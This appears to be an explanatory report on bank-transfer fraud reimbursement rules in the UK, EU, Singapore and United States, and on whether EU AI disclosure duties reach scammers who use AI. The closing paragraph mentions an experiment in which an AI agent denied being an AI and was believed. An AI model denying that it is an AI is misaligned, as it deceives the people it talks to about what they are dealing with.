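Most victims can expect worse odds. The team forwards only cases that meet its criteria, and the average loss in those cases was about $233,000. Victims filed 24,768 complaints about business email compromise that year, about seven for every case in which the team acted. Even when money is frozen, the victim may not get it back.

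### Who gets a refund in the UK

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. The rule covers transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, and a similar rule covers CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments.

The reimbursement rules protect individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The limit is £85,000 per claim. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the original plan was £415,000. The victim's payment firm may deduct up to £100.

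The payment firm that sent the money refunds the victim, normally within five business days, and the payment firm that received it then pays half of the refund. If a shop with six employees loses £100,000 to a false invoice, it can get back £85,000, with each payment firm paying £42,500. The receiving firm generally paid nothing under the earlier voluntary code, but now has a financial reason to look for mule accounts, which people use to receive and move stolen money for criminals.

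The reimbursement rule does not cover large companies deceived into making wire transfers. Even if the British company in the fake-executive case had qualified, an £85,000 refund would have covered less than 1% of the roughly £9 million it allegedly lost. The rule also excludes payments sent directly to accounts abroad.

The reimbursement rule also has a gap for romance-baiting scams. It doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or payments between a person's own accounts unless somebody else controls the receiving account. A victim who buys cryptocurrency in their own name and then sends it to a fake trading platform may therefore get nothing back. Romance-baiting scams often move money this way, so the rule is weakest against the kind of fraud where long AI-assisted conversations help criminals most.

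### Did the British rule reduce fraud?

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, 88% of the money in qualifying claims. There were about 301,500 of these claims, and the average claim was roughly £1,200. Most cases are therefore far smaller than the typical business email compromise. The cap affects fewer than 1% of claims, but some of the victims affected have lost their life savings.

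Other refund figures differ widely because they count different losses. The regulator's announcement *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* says firms now refund 97% of in-scope claims. Frontier Economics found that the share of losses refunded across all authorised fraud, including cases outside the rule, rose from 54% to 65%. That share ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they recorded claims differently.

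Frontier Economics also estimates that losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell most at the firms that had had the most fraud, which the evaluators take as a sign that the new incentives worked. This is plausible, since many of these firms had previously refunded little. But firms with unusually high losses in one year often improve the next anyway, and the rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no control group.

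The figure also leaves out many long scams. To compare the two periods fairly, the evaluators counted only losses that victims had reported within six months. Someone who believes for a year that their investment is growing would not be counted. This helps to explain why Frontier Economics found a fall while UK Finance, which counts a case when the bank closes it, reported record investment and romance losses for 2025.

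Some criminals may have switched to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses to international scams rose by £39 million a year, but the evaluators could not tell how much of this the rule had caused. They estimate that the rule saves £17 million to £29 million a year after the extra costs of preventing fraud and handling claims. If it caused the whole rise in international scams, and unreported scams fell as much as reported ones, the estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

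Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is larger, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly through AI. That may be right, but the evaluation does not estimate how much fraud would have grown.

### Do refunds make people careless?

People may take less care if they expect to be reimbursed. The British rule allows firms to refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear and specific warning, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to resist. The £100 deduction also means that most customers still lose some money.

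The Payment Systems Regulator replies that there has been no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. This figure is weak evidence because it depends on how strict the firms are. Frontier Economics' results presentation, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), reports that one firm refused more than a quarter of cases for this reason, while others refused none.

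Most consumers can't have become careless because of the reimbursement policy, since only 24% of those surveyed knew about it. The number of fraudulent payments also fell by 12%. It rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value scams such as goods that never arrive. Buyers may have become less careful with small purchases, or criminals may have turned to amounts that banks examine less closely.

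The objection is least convincing for romance-baiting and impersonation. A victim who believes that the investment is real, or that the caller works for their bank, sees no risk to weigh against a possible refund. Refunds may also make people report sooner, which helps banks find the accounts receiving the money.

In response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, said that only banks reimburse victims, that this "is not stopping fraud", and that most scams start online or through telecoms. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost of reimbursement, but they are right that others could act sooner. A dating site or messaging company may be able to stop a scam weeks before the first payment.

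### How the EU, Singapore and the United States differ

Under the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, an online platform will have to compensate payment firms that have refunded fraud victims if it knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A platform will owe nothing under this provision for a fake advertisement that nobody has told it about, so banks will have a strong reason to report such content quickly.

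The right to a refund is narrower than in the UK but has a higher limit. If a criminal poses as the customer's bank or other payment firm, that firm must refund the full amount, provided the customer reports the fraud to both the police and the firm. Someone deceived by a false romance or a cloned relative's voice does not qualify under this rule. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) adds that payment firms will be liable for authorised fraud if they failed to take adequate precautions.

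Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* explains that payment firms will have to check that the payee's name matches the account for all credit transfers, and cover fraud losses if the check fails. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025. A European Parliament committee approved the agreed text of the new regulation on 5 May 2026, and Ecovis expects it to apply about 21 months after publication, which means 2028 at the earliest.

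Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing in which a criminal impersonates a trusted organisation, steals the victim's login details and makes payments without permission. The bank bears the loss if it failed to carry out specified duties, such as sending immediate payment alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block fraudulent text messages, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing. The framework does not cover payments that victims make themselves.

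Singapore instead tries to stop those payments. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of somebody they believe is about to send money to a scammer, initially for up to 30 days. This seriously limits people's control of their own money, but it suits romance-baiting better than a warning does, because victims often defend the criminal.

In the United States, federal law generally protects consumers when somebody else makes an electronic payment from their account without permission, but usually not when they are tricked into sending the money themselves. The distinction can seem arbitrary. If a fake bank employee obtains the victim's password and makes the transfer, the bank normally has to refund it, but not if he persuades the victim to make it.

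Companies come under separate state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. A company is generally responsible for a wire that an authorised employee sends, even if a deepfake persuaded the employee to send it. The receiving bank can also rely on the account number alone, unless it actually knows that the account belongs to someone other than the named recipient.

A metal products company, Studco, lost more than $550,000 under this rule after criminals posing as its steel supplier sent new bank details. The account belonged to somebody else, and Studco sued the credit union that held it. A trial court ordered the credit union to pay, but a federal appeals court reversed that in March 2025 because the credit union had not actually known that the names didn't match. A rule like this gives banks less reason to compare the names.

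| | Refund for victims who send the money themselves | Who pays | Large company deceived into a wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually, up to £85,000 | The sending and receiving firms, half each | Not covered |
| EU, from 2028 at the earliest | In full if the criminal posed as the victim's payment firm | The victim's payment firm, sometimes compensated by a platform | Not covered by that refund |
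| Singapore | No, only for certain payments made with stolen login details | The bank, then the telephone company, if at fault | Not covered |
| United States | Generally no | Usually the victim | Generally not covered |

A large company in any country therefore has to rely mainly on its own payment checks. It may have insurance or be able to sue, but neither is as reliable as telephoning to confirm a payment before sending it.

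### Can a duty to disclose AI affect criminals?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the material is artificial.

Developers must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic sound, pictures, video and text. An amendment gave developers until 2 December 2026 to comply if their systems were already on the market. Breaking the Article 50 rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

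The threat of a fine won't make a criminal who already risks prison for fraud disclose that his caller is an AI. A scam compound has no published turnover and may be beyond the reach of European regulators. Disclosure duties can still affect criminals through the legitimate companies whose products they use. If a company that sells automated callers builds in an announcement at the start of each call, a criminal has to remove it or find another tool. In the loan-renewal experiment, such an announcement cut purchases by almost 80%.

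Much of what scam workers now do with AI would fall outside the informing and marking duties, even if both were perfectly enforced. The duty to inform people applies to AI systems that interact with them directly, so it doesn't cover a worker who asks ChatGPT for a reply and pastes it into WhatsApp, because the victim is talking to a human. The marking duty has an exception for tools that only help with standard editing, which could cover polishing a worker's own draft.

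The rules could also give people false confidence. If honest companies always disclose automated callers, customers may start to assume that any caller who doesn't disclose being automated is human. The participants in the WhatsApp experiment already believed an AI agent when it denied being an AI.
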